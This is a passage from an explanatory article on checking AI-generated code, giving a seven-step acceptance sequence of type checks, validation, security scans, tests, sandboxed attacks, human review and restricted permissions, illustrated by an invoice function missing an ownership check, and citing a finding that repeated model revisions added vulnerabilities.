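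Researchers could easily test how a passed type check affects reviewers. They could show `getInvoice` to two groups, tell only one that it had passed a strict type check, and compare how many people in each group noticed the missing ownership check. Meanwhile, a team can ask reviewers to check specific things that the type checker doesn't, such as who is allowed to see the data.

### A sequence of checks for accepting code

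It makes sense to run the fastest checks first. Pourleyli and colleagues' scanners took 77 seconds for all 1,355 files, while the two stages that used a language model took nearly 29 hours. For code that handles money, personal data or untrusted input, a reasonable sequence is:

| Check | Fault it detects | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strict type check, with no new escape hatches | Text where the code needs a number | Wrong logic within the right types |
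| 2. Validation of all incoming data | An invoice with no amount | A valid request for someone else's invoice |
| 3. Security scan | A database query built from a customer's text | Missing authorisation |
| 4. Tests of the requirements, including random inputs | Tax subtracted instead of added | A requirement that nobody wrote down |
| 5. Attacks in a container with time and memory limits | Access to another user's data, unsafe paths, resource exhaustion | An attack that nobody tried |
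| 6. Human review of the types, tests and access rules | A rule that locks out the accountant | A subtle fault in long or complex code |
| 7. Restricted permissions when the program runs | An attempt to open a forbidden file | Misuse of a permission the program needs |

`getInvoice` would probably pass the first four checks and fail the fifth, when Bob asks for Alice's invoice. If nobody tried that attack, a reviewer might still notice the problem. Restricted permissions wouldn't help, because the invoice service needs access to every customer's invoices.

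Whenever the model changes the code to fix a fault, the new version should go through the whole sequence again. Kadam describes an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly tried to improve ten secure programs. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6 per cent.
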